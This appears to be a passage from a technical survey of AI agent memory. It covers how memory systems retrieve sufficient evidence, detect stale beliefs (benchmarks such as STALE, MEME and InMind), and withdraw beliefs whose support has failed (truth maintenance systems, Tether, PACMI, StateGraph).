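Mullick and Tüzün did not test whether better judgments lead to better answers, but they found that a search could use the names to bring up more of the records an agent needs to see. An ordinary search for the five most similar records found 54 of 104 records the agent should not rely on. When the search also fetched the inactive records under any matching attribute, it found 85. This extra fetch worked equally well whether a model or the name lookup triggered it. But an agent may still misuse a record it has seen, especially if an unmarked copy of the old fact appears next to it.

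### Relevant records can be insufficient

A search of an agent's memory can return notes on the right topic that don't answer the question. In an example from *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The memory holds the order date, 5 February, in one session and the arrival date, 10 February, in another. The search returns the order and other notes about photography but misses the arrival, and the agent replies with something about selling an old tripod.

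Li, Li and colleagues borrow a distinction from the law of evidence. A single record is relevant if it bears on the question, while a set of records is sufficient if someone could work out the answer from it. In symbols, for a question q with the correct answer y* and a set of retrieved records E,

S(q, E) = 1 if q and E together determine y*, and 0 otherwise.

A common way to evaluate retrieval is to check whether the search found at least one of the records needed for the answer. In the example, a search that found only the order would pass this test, even though the order doesn't give the delivery time.

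Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, measured how often this happens on LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations on which Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem. Searches of the memory system they used, NEMORI, found all the necessary evidence for only 68.8 percent of the questions. The model answered about 93 percent of those questions correctly. NEMORI had kept nearly all of the original conversations, so most of the evidence its searches missed was still in memory, and an agent that replied "I have no record of that" would usually have been wrong.

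Both groups had a model list the pieces of information a question required and then search for those that were missing. Li, Yang and colleagues' system, QEMem, raised the share of questions with complete evidence to 92.8 percent and accuracy from 80.7 to 91.4 percent. Nearly all the gain came from questions where NEMORI's search had been incomplete. Li, Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.4 to 82.2 percent on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with about 40 sessions of conversation per question.

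Memory systems differ in how they decide when to stop searching. QEMem has the model judge whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identify what is still missing. Li, Li and colleagues don't rely on such a judgment, because the only measures of sufficiency they trust require the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have. Their system instead stops after three rounds, six searches or 30 new records. Li, Yang and colleagues also set a fixed limit and describe their model's judgments as approximate. Reaching a limit doesn't show that the memory lacks the answer, so an agent that stops for this reason should record "not found after six searches" rather than "no such record".

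### InMind

An agent may also fail to search for a fact because nothing in the request suggests it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has told an agent about an allergy to tree nuts and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer. But neither the request nor the stored note mentions almonds, and a search for records similar to "macaron recipe" doesn't find the allergy. The language model can list the ingredients of macarons, but it can't connect them to the allergy if the note isn't retrieved.

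Their benchmark, InMind, has 125 tasks of this kind, most of them based on public sources such as allergen guidance and workplace safety rules. The researchers inserted each personal fact into a long conversation history and followed it with 38 more sessions. They then asked for the fact directly and made a request that depended on it. As a control, they placed the fact next to the request to check whether the model could connect the two.

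| Condition | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| The agent has to recall the fact when asked directly | 76.0 to 100% |
| The model sees the fact next to the indirect request | 84.0% |
| The agent has to retrieve the fact for the indirect request | 3.2 to 14.4% |
| A profile that stays visible holds what the user has said | 68.8% |

The ranges cover six memory systems, all tested with GPT-5-mini as the answering model. The relevant fact reached the model in at most 12 percent of the indirect requests. A user who checks the memory by asking "What am I allergic to?" would get the right answer and reasonably expect the agent to take the allergy into account.

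These numbers don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Li, Du and colleagues removed 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks for having a fact that resembled the request too closely. The failure isn't specific to allergies. Suppose a coding agent has noted that the test database contains real customers' email addresses, and the user asks it to try out the new newsletter function. The request mentions neither the database nor customers, but running the test would send the newsletter to all of them.

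Keeping facts in view before the request arrives recovered most of the lost accuracy, but space is limited. Hermes Agent's file, for example, holds only 2,200 characters. A list of attribute names like Mullick and Tüzün's would take less space than the full entries. A model that sees "food_allergies" in the list before it writes a macaron recipe might recognize that allergies are relevant and look up the entry, whereas a similarity search over the names would probably miss it because "food_allergies" doesn't resemble "macaron".

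### What no list reveals

Suppose API X has a second rate limit for file uploads that the agent has never heard of. The agent's memory has no open question about that limit and no empty field for it. A false completeness statement, such as "these are all of API X's limits", can even hide the gap.

Comparing similar entries can reveal some gaps of this kind. If the agent's notes give an owner and an access method for every service except API X, then API X probably has them too and the notes are incomplete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a program that infers from an incomplete knowledge base which properties every member of a class must have. About 80 percent of the properties it identified were correct, but it found only 40 percent of those it should have.

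It is also possible to estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has marks. Researchers have applied a related method, the Good-Turing estimator, to Wikidata:

N̂ = D / (1 − f₁/n)

The estimated total number of items is N̂ = D / (1 − f₁/n), where D is the number of items already recorded, n is the number of different items in a new sample, and f₁ is how many of those appear exactly once. Suppose an agent has notes on 30 kinds of error from API X, and this week's logs contain 20 kinds, five of which occur only once. The estimate is 30 / (1 − 5/20) = 40, so the notes probably lack about ten kinds.

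Razniewski and colleagues point out that the sample has to come from the world, not from the knowledge base. An agent that rereads its own notes will keep finding the same 30 kinds of error and may conclude that there are no others. Even an outside sample can mislead if it isn't random. For example, a week without file uploads won't contain upload errors. In tests on Wikidata, such estimates approached the true number for five of eight classes.

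### How benchmarks score abstention

If an agent can't find an answer, it should say so. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) includes deciding when not to answer among the basic tasks of agent memory. Benchmarks call this abstention but give it little weight. According to *DeferMem* (2026), 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions contain a false premise to test whether a system abstains. A system that never abstained would therefore lose only six percentage points.

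Comparing words with a reference answer doesn't work for unanswerable questions, because there are many ways to say that the information is missing. *ENGRAM* (2025) treats abstention as a decision and omits the word-overlap scores. *HEAMS* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the response correctly identifies the question as unanswerable. The response passes if it says that the information is incomplete, or that the memory has related information but not what the user asked for. The grader answers only yes or no, so the score doesn't show whether the agent can distinguish "I have no record of a rate limit" from "there is a limit, but nobody knows it". *MEME*'s Absence task covers a related case, in which a change elsewhere makes a stored fact uncertain.

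A system can answer ordinary questions accurately and still fail to abstain when it should. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 93.9 percent of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than abstentions, compared with 62.7 percent for the least accurate system. The most accurate system still made up the fewest answers because it was wrong less often, but a user has less warning when it is wrong.

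Telling a model to abstain when unsure can make it abstain even when it has the answer. In an exploratory experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. For 74 questions about facts that had changed, the researchers gave the model only the current fact, yet it answered "UNKNOWN" to 46 and answered only 28 correctly. On questions about facts that had not changed, it answered 25 of 26 correctly. The researchers later replaced the prompt, partly because so many abstentions hid how often the model would have chosen an outdated fact.

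A benchmark should therefore count unnecessary abstentions as well as invented answers. Mullick and Tüzün's design would suit this because asking the same question with and without the relevant record shows whether the agent is responding to its memory or to the question's wording. The scoring should also reflect what the agent can do next. A chat assistant may have to stop at "I don't know", but a coding agent that finds no rate limit in its notes can open the provider's documentation, and it should get credit for doing so before it sends the batch.

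## How well do agents notice that a stored belief is out of date?

Agents usually notice that a stored belief is out of date when someone states the new value outright. They do much worse when they have to infer the change from other new information, and in one 2026 benchmark six memory systems almost never made the inference. Recent models can often make it if they see only the relevant evidence, so much of the difficulty is in gathering that evidence. A system can try to gather it at write time, when new information arrives, or at read time, when someone asks a question.

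### Three ways a belief becomes stale

Suppose the coding agent's memory contains the entry "API X allows 100 requests per minute". This entry could become stale in three ways:

- Explicit correction: the provider emails the team that the limit has risen from 100 to 200.
- Implied change: a log shows that 180 requests succeeded within one minute. Nobody has mentioned the limit, but it can't still be 100.
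- Changed dependency: the team moves to a different subscription, as in the earlier example. The news doesn't mention the limit, so the agent has to remember that the two are connected.

### Explicit corrections

The simple rule of using the newest statement about a fact handles most explicit corrections. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) applied this rule to MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes long lists of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. The rule alone answered 80.25 percent of the questions correctly. Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark, because the reference answers to 67 questions depend on statements that the list had already replaced. In *TEPA* (2026), the same rule answered 89.0 percent of one-step questions correctly, compared with 58.3 percent for a memory that only added entries.

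To apply the rule, a system has to recognize that two entries are about the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated value first for 53 percent of the questions, because the old and new statements name the same subject and match the question roughly equally well.

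Overwriting any stored entry that looked similar enough to the new one worked better. It put the current value first for 85.9 percent of questions when every statement used full names. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 51.3 percent. A program that matched names in both the stored statements and the questions reached 83.1 percent on the short forms, so part of the problem is keeping track of which names refer to the same thing.

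### STALE

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios. In each one, an early conversation supports a belief about the user, and a later one undermines it without saying so. Unrelated conversations surround the two, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

Half the scenarios involve implied changes (Type I conflicts). For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The other half involve changed dependencies (Type II conflicts). For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, which makes cycling a bad suggestion for a while.

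Each scenario comes with three queries, for 1,200 in all:

- State resolution asks about the old belief directly: does the user still commute by bike?
- Premise resistance takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The model should reject the premise.
- Implicit policy adaptation requests something that depends on the new situation, such as a commute plan for this week, without mentioning the bike or the injury.

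The table shows the percentage of correct responses for Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The Claude Opus 4.6 scores come from icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository.

| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false premise | Adapts its behavior | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
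| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0, using GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was the best model without a special memory system. Most systems scored far lower, and eight of the 15 other than CUPMem scored below 10 percent overall. Gemini recognized 92 percent of the Type I changes when asked about them directly, but when a question assumed the old belief was still true, it rejected that premise in only 30 percent of the same scenarios. Users will rarely ask the direct question before making a request that depends on the belief, such as asking for a bike maintenance plan after they have stopped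 riding.

Some Type II answers are debatable. In one example, a user who lived in Portland mentions relentless dry heat and a scorpion in their boot. The benchmark treats this as showing that they no longer live there, but they could be on a trip. A careful agent would note the doubt and ask, so a low score may partly reflect reasonable caution.

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, found the new information for 67.8 percent of the adaptation queries, but still answered 78.6 percent of those incorrectly. The problem began when the new information arrived. LightMem retrieved the old entry for comparison in 60.5 percent of cases, but classified only 3.3 percent of these old entries as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory with nothing to show which one was current.

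### What CUPMem changes

CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. When a new session arrives, a language model extracts anything that may have changed in the user's life. The system then looks for old entries that the change might affect, including entries on other subjects. News of a move, for example, leads it to check entries about commuting. The model gives each of these entries one of four labels:

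- KEEP: the entry still holds.
- STALE: it no longer holds, and the system keeps it only as history.
- REPLACE: a new value takes its place.
- UNKNOWN: the old value is unsafe to use, and nothing has settled the new one.

At read time, the answering model treats only active entries as current. If a question presupposes a stale entry, CUPMem blocks the premise. This blocking probably explains much of its lead on false premises, so the overall score doesn't isolate the benefit of revising at write time. CUPMem was also much better at recognizing changes than at acting on them. Its adaptation scores of 32 and 43 percent were below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, may partly explain the gap.

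In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt CUPMem with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and it scored 51.7 percent on STALE, compared with the earlier 68.0 percent. They used their own implementation and a different overall measure, so the drop doesn't show that the newer model did worse, but it is a reason not to treat 68 percent as settled.

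### MEME's dependency graphs

In STALE, the model has to infer that a broken leg affects cycling, whereas in *MEME*, also from May 2026, the user says which facts depend on which. *MEME* uses two graphs of facts, one about a person's life and one about a software project, with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it. The personal graph has 39 facts and 34 arrows.

For each of 100 episodes, a program picks a starting fact, such as where the user lives, and assigns values to it and to the facts around it. Language models turn most of these facts into conversations, which the researchers mix with unrelated ones. Later, the starting fact changes. The program follows the arrows to calculate the right answer for each dependent fact v:

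v* = φᵥ(u*) if the user gave a rule φᵥ, and "uncertain" if not

Here u* is the new value of the fact on which v depends. The Cascade task covers facts with a rule, and the Absence task covers facts without one.

In one episode, the user bikes to work because they live in the Zaravel Heights district, and they say they will take the subway if they move. Suppose they also say that their commute takes 25 minutes and that this depends on where they live. Then they move to another city.

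| Fact | Before the move | What the user said | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way to work | Bike | "If I move, I'll take the subway" | Subway (Cascade) |
| Commute time | 25 minutes | "This depends on where I live" | Unknown (Absence) |

The agent should replace the stored commute time with an open question: "How long is the commute from the new home? It took 25 minutes before the move. Ask the user or look up the route." Deleting the entry would also stop the agent from giving the wrong number, but a later session would have no sign that the commute time needs checking.

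MEME gives credit only if a system answers correctly both before and after the change, so a system can't pass the Absence task by never storing the fact. But the grader accepts a plain "I don't know", so a system could pass by losing the old value at the right time, without connecting it to the change.

The six memory systems tested all used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025. They averaged 3 percent on Cascade and 2 percent on Absence, compared with 62 percent when asked to repeat an unchanged fact word for word. After the move in the example above, one system still answered, "You bike to work."

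### Where the six systems failed

To answer a Cascade question, a system has to store both the rule and the change, retrieve them together, and use them. The researchers traced one episode, about a change in a software project, through all six systems to find where each one failed. Most had stored both the rule and the change. Four failed at retrieval: a keyword search; Graphiti, which stores facts as a network; an implementation of Karpathy's wiki; and MD-flat, in which the agent keeps all its notes in one text file. The wiki, for example, had recorded the change in its daily log, but the agent answered from a topic page that still showed the old value. Mem0 and a similarity search over raw text both gave the answering model the change, but it still answered with the old value.

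This explains why retrieving more text did little. The researchers raised the number of results to as many as 40 for the two raw-text searches and Mem0, now with Claude Sonnet 4 answering. Cascade never rose above 2 percent, though Absence improved for the raw-text searches, peaking at 22 and 24 percent with 20 results. With 20 or 40 results, the model already had both the rule and the change in 45 percent of the Cascade failures and 84 percent of the Absence failures. It didn't use them, so more results couldn't help. In the remaining failures, even 40 results didn't include both.

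Better prompts for storing and retrieving information didn't solve the problem either. An automatic optimizer tuned these prompts for four systems, and the winning version for three of them included advice about dependencies. Cascade and Absence scores stayed near zero, although this test used only ten episodes.

A different prompt for the answering model did help when the evidence had already been retrieved. It told the model to find the rule, check whether the fact behind it had changed, then state the value. The similarity search rose to 34 percent on Cascade and 42 percent on Absence, and Mem0 rose to 12 and 38 percent. The four systems that had failed at retrieval gained at most 16 points. The prompt isn't a practical fix because it gives the model the method that the benchmark is supposed to test. When applied to every question, it also cut word-for-word recall from at least 95 percent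 to 55 percent for both raw-text searches.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and plain files

The largest improvement came from having a stronger model maintain the notes. On 20 episodes, Claude Opus 4.7 edited MD-flat's text file while Claude Sonnet 4 answered the questions.

| Task | File kept by GPT-4.1 mini | File kept by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 0% | 32% |
| Absence | 8% | 60% |
| No longer reporting a deleted fact | 20% | 80% |
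| Combining several facts | 65% | 80% |
| Repeating a fact word for word | 95% | 60% |
| Listing all past values of a fact | 70% | 20% |

When Opus stored how the user got to work, it also noted that this depended on the user's home. When news of the move arrived, it searched the file for entries that mentioned the home and changed them. A later search for "How do I get to work?" could find "subway" directly, so Sonnet 4 didn't have to infer anything.

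Opus made almost no difference to Mem0 or Graphiti, which stayed at or below 4 percent on both tasks. Both break conversations into short facts, which removes conditional wording such as "if I move". So the approach needs both a capable model and a format that keeps the condition.

It cost $1.52 per episode, about 23 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini at 6.5 cents. The losses on the last two tasks probably come from the same tendency to rewrite entries. Changing an entry in place can remove the exact wording and the earlier values unless the model keeps them.

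Even when given only the correct and relevant facts, Sonnet 4 scored 60 percent on Cascade and 80 percent on Absence. With Opus's notes, it therefore reached about half of its best possible score on Cascade and three quarters on Absence. Opus 4.7, answering from the same correct facts, averaged 91 percent across all six tasks.

### Reconciling at read time

MEME's results make read-time reasoning look hopeless partly because they come from older models. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark in October 2026.

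| What the answering model receives | Model | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant evidence, in order | GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 36% |
| Only the relevant evidence, in order | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 92% |
| The full transcript | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 24% |
| What a memory system retrieves | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 to 9% | 11 to 20% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for waiting until read time to revise beliefs. Nobody had revised anything in advance, and the model still inferred most of the changes from the original conversations. But the researchers had selected the relevant passages for it. With the full transcript, which held the same evidence in about 35,000 tokens, Absence fell from 92 to 24 percent. A newer answering model therefore helps little unless the search also improves, and the search is difficult because a question about commute time shares few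 words with the news of a move.

When somebody replaces a fact directly, reconciling the versions at read time can take very little work. Murshed compared two systems that always ranked the same statement first. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other still returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly with the first system and 32.7 percent with the second. When each statement came with its year, both systems reached 98.3 percent. A date wouldn't help with the commute, though, because "25 minutes" may well be the newest statement about it.

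Another option is to check the answer before the user sees it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 draft answers to all of STALE's queries from a short selection of retrieved passages. These drafts scored 39.5 percent. An auditing system then listed what had changed in the user's life and checked whether each draft fit the new situation, even if the draft never mentioned that situation. This raised the score to 73.6 percent, at a cost of about 34 cents per scenario.

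The audit also triggered rewrites of answers that had been fine. It did this on 80 percent of questions where nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that could only repair errors triggered rewrites in 3 percent of these cases and still scored 72.3 percent on STALE, so most of the extra questions did little to improve the score.

### Revising at write time

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for write-time revision. It adapts STALE's Type II scenarios so that an agent leaves a team, the others change the shared plans, and the agent comes back. The paper's own system, also called TRACE, checks the agent's old memories when it returns. On a subset of these episodes with Qwen3.5-122B, CUPMem, which revises memories at write time, scored 80.6 percent and TRACE scored 58.9 percent. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per episode,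 four times as many as TRACE. CUPMem's advantage may shrink as models improve, since TRACE scored 88.8 percent on a larger set with Gemini 3 Flash, but Xiong and colleagues didn't run CUPMem with that model.

Which approach takes less work depends on how the agent uses its memory. Revision at write time happens once and benefits every later question. An agent that answers questions about the same user every day could soon save more work than the revision took. One that stores thousands of observations and rarely looks at them again would do better to wait, since it would only have to check the entries it needs for a task.

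Mistakes made when writing to memory are harder to undo, however. Murshed also tested ERASE, a method in which a model edits or deletes stored facts whenever a new one arrives. With Qwen2.5 14B, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and searches no longer found any version of 13.3 percent of the facts tested. With the stronger GLM-4.6, the system led to correct answers 98 percent of the time when statements used full names.

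Marking an entry as outdated is safer than deleting it, but only if later searches take the mark into account. In Murshed's test, Graphiti correctly marked most of the outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current value first for only 34.7 percent of questions. When Murshed moved the facts still marked as valid to the top of the results, that share rose to 83.3 percent.

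The commute example suggests a way to combine the two approaches. At write time, the agent only has to notice that the move might affect the commute time, mark the entry as doubtful, and keep the old value with the reason for the doubt. It can find out the new time when a task needs it. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary check, whereas a mistaken deletion could lose the fact for good. CUPMem's UNKNOWN label works in much the same way. The agent would still have to limit how many entries it marks, or it would ask the user too many questions, as happened in Sun and He's audit.

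This works less well when a change has effects several steps away. A move might change the commute, which changes when the user has to leave home, which rules out a morning appointment. Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases with chains of different lengths and scored systems out of 100 on finding the entries that no longer held. Their version of CUPMem scored 75.8 when the affected entry was one step from the change and 49.1 when it was three or more steps away. There were only ten cases of the longest kind, but *RECON* (2026), a larger benchmark with 1,604 questions, also found that longer chains limited performance, even when the system received a complete graph of the dependencies.

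## How can a belief be withdrawn when its source no longer supports it?

An agent can withdraw a belief whose source has failed if it recorded what the belief was based on when it stored it. Programs could do this in the 1970s, and several systems from 2026 do it for notes in ordinary language. They work well when the recorded links between entries are complete. But a language model usually has to infer those links, and if it misses one, the dependent belief stays in memory with no sign that it has lost its support.

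### Truth maintenance systems

Jon Doyle developed the truth maintenance system at MIT in the late 1970s and published the classic version in 1979. The system records the justifications for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the justifications change. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the inferences and reports each one to the system, which therefore has the record of sources that AGM lacks.

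Each statement is a node in a graph, and a justification lists the nodes that together support a statement. The system labels a node IN if it has at least one valid justification and OUT if it has none. OUT means that the program has no reason to believe the statement, not that the statement is false, and the opposite statement may be OUT as well.

A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of university notes, describes justifications with an in-list and an out-list. A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT. An agent could therefore believe that API X is working as long as "API X has reported an outage" is OUT. The system doesn't interpret the statements, so it treats "API X is down" and "API X is not down" as unrelated unless a justification connects them.

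Suppose the coding agent has two pieces of evidence about API X, a usage log and an email from the provider. It draws three conclusions from them, and then finds out that the log belongs to another account.

| Node | Statement | Support | After the agent withdraws L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | The log shows API X throttling our import on 3 March | Premise | OUT |
| E | The provider's email says our plan has a rate limit | Premise | IN |
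| A | API X limits our requests | L alone, or E alone | IN |
| B | Our import went over the limit on 3 March | L | OUT |
| C | The rate limit caused the timeouts | A and B together | OUT |

*Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a page of lecture notes, lists the steps. The system collects every node that depends on the changed node, directly or through other nodes, which here means A, B and C. It then looks for another valid justification for each one and marks the node OUT if it finds none. The system keeps A because the email supports it, but marks B OUT because it has no other support, and C OUT because it depends on B.

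The replacement justification must not depend on the node itself, even indirectly. Otherwise "API X is down" could justify "our agents avoid API X", which could justify "API X is down", and the system would keep both beliefs without any outside evidence.

The justifications stay in the graph when a node is labeled OUT. If the log turns out to be the agent's own after all, the system can relabel B and C as IN without repeating the reasoning.

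In *An Assumption-Based TMS*, De Kleer (1986) instead gives each node a list of the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the example, A has the sets {L} and {E}, while B and C each have only {L}. C also follows from {L, E}, but the system omits that set because L alone is enough. To find what would remain without the log, the program ignores every set that contains L, which leaves only A with a set, {E}.

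This suits an agent that hasn't yet established whose log it is, because it can compare both possibilities without relabeling the graph each time. However, DeCoste (1991) reported that the lists tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. For example, a conclusion that needs ten facts, each with two independent sources, can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

Both versions rely on the problem solver to report its justifications. A language model that writes "API X limits our requests" in a notes file does not report a justification unless the memory system prompts it to.

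### Tether

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a system that requests those links. It is for agents that verify software and other objects before publishing them and remember the verdicts to avoid repeating slow checks.

In one simulated history, a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which carries a signature made with a key called onyx. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The memory still contains the passing result, and a search for "grouse" returns nothing about the key.

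An object's version v passes at time t if its own condition holds and everything it rests on passes too:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₙ)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the versions that v rests on directly. After each session, a language model writes the new entries and lists those versions with each verdict. This is a good time to list them because the user has often just pasted a file that names them.

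At read time, an ordinary program follows the links through the whole memory, including entries that the search didn't retrieve. If it reaches a version that has failed or has no settled verdict, or finds a newer version of the same object, it shows the original verdict to the agent as unsettled. The agent can then run the check again. Following the links takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

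Wang and colleagues tested Tether with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 720 requests. The table covers objects that should have failed because of a fault in something they depended on, and gives the average number of checks per object across all requests.

| Memory | Faulty objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
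| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, withdrawing all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether requires fewer checks than withdrawing everything, but it is no safer. A-MEM and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent rechecked most objects despite having a memory.

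In these tests, the user stated what an object rested on in the same message that asked for the check. Tether did much worse when that information came in a different session. The agent published 9.4 percent of the faulty objects when the information came one session before the check, and 22.1 percent when it came two sessions after. The model had recorded only 84 percent of the links in the first case and 66 percent in the second. Across all the timings, the agent published just one of 370 faulty objects whose chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent should still check everything if the links are incomplete and even one bad publication is unacceptable.

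Missing links did more harm than false ones. Removing 20 percent of Tether's links raised the share of faulty objects published to 21.2 percent. Adding about 20 percent more links at random only increased the number of checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. If rechecking takes little effort, a model that is unsure whether one entry depends on another should record the link.

Links also don't help if nobody records the failure. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30 percent of the faulty objects. About half of these errors came from missing links, and the rest from failures that the user had reported but the model hadn't written down.

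### PACMI

Tether can treat every withdrawn verdict the same way because a tool exists to check it again. Most notes in an agent's memory have no such tool. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each entry one of four states:

- Active: the agent can use it as current.
- Needs verification: something that supported it has changed.
- Historical only: it describes a past decision or situation.
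- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.

Suppose an agent's memory contains an entry that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. The entry supports the claim that the hotel suits the trip, and the user relied on that claim to choose the hotel. The agent then learns that the hotel is full. A language model compares this news with the stored entries and identifies the old entry it replaces, which becomes superseded. A program then follows the links from the old entry. A "supports" link leads to the claim, which now needs verification. A "used by" link leads from the claim to the user's choice, which becomes historical only.

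PACMI uses these states when it searches, favoring active entries for questions about the present and superseded and historical ones for questions about the past. It also checks whether a question assumes something outdated and, if so, gives the answering model both the old fact and the current one.

PACMI answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative, a system modeled on A-MEM. The difference came entirely from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without its premise check, PACMI scored 83 percent.

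There is less evidence that following the links improved the answers. Turning this step off raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.0574). Each case had only six old entries, and the answering model received up to five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway.

Human annotators also supplied the links, and every case had the same chain of three entries. PACMI found all the affected entries, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that the program follows its links correctly. A deployed agent would have to find the links itself, the step where Tether lost most of its accuracy.

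### Checking for other support

Tether and PACMI would both treat node A in the API X example differently from Doyle's system. If the memory linked A to both the log and the email, Tether would withdraw A as soon as the log failed, and PACMI would mark it as needing verification. Tether's rule makes sense for software, since a library needs all of its components to be sound. Applied to ordinary beliefs, it would raise doubts about many that still have good evidence.

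StateGraph, developed by Wang and colleagues, does look for other support. For each possible link, it prompts a language model to judge whether the dependent entry would still hold if the premise failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the entry wouldn't hold, and weak if the premise contributes but the entry could survive without it. Yiqi Wang, first author of the Tether and PACMI papers, also worked on StateGraph, so the three sets of results aren't fully independent.

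When a premise fails, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent entry only if it finds no independent support for it. It marks an entry as uncertain if the entry has only a weak link and no other support. On its developers' 50 test cases, the rate of wrongful withdrawals was 5.2 percent. The rate rose to 21 percent without the search for other support, and to 25 percent when the system marked every entry it reached as stale.

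However, finding the links was again the weak point. StateGraph's first step proposed only 62.5 percent of the true dependencies, so the later steps never received the rest. StateGraph also uses the same model to judge the type of each link, its strength and whether other support exists, so the model may repeat one mistake at every stage.

### Which dependent beliefs need repair?

A complete set of links may not be necessary. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, distinguish three groups of entries that a corrected fact might affect:

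- Structural descendants are all the entries derived from that fact, directly or through others.
- Update-sensitive descendants are those whose correct value changes because of the correction.
- Stale descendants are those whose stored value is wrong after the correction.

An entry can be update-sensitive without being stale if the model stored it incorrectly. For example, the model may have written "no" when the answer was "yes", and the correction then makes "no" the right answer.

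Chae and colleagues simulated 50 histories about a supply chain. Each had 24 source facts, six of them wrong until a correction arrived 20 steps later. A language model answered yes-or-no questions from these facts, stored its conclusions, and drew further conclusions from them in chains of up to five levels. Another model recorded which entries materially supported each conclusion. After a correction, a program followed these links from the corrected fact and replaced each conclusion it found with a newly derived one.

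Only about a quarter of the structural descendants were stale. In the longest chains, the model's links reached 50 to 51 percent of the structural descendants, but across all chain lengths they reached 95 to 100 percent of the stale ones. A random graph with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links at every node reached only 66 to 68 percent of the stale entries, so the choice of links mattered more than their number.

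The model did well because it nearly always recorded a certificate, Chae and colleagues' term for a set of supports that is enough to guarantee the conclusion. In the API X example, the log and the email are each a certificate for A. Suppose the memory links A only to the log. If the email turns out to be wrong, A correctly stays, because the log still supports it. If the log fails, the program derives A again from all the available evidence, finds the email, and links A to that instead.

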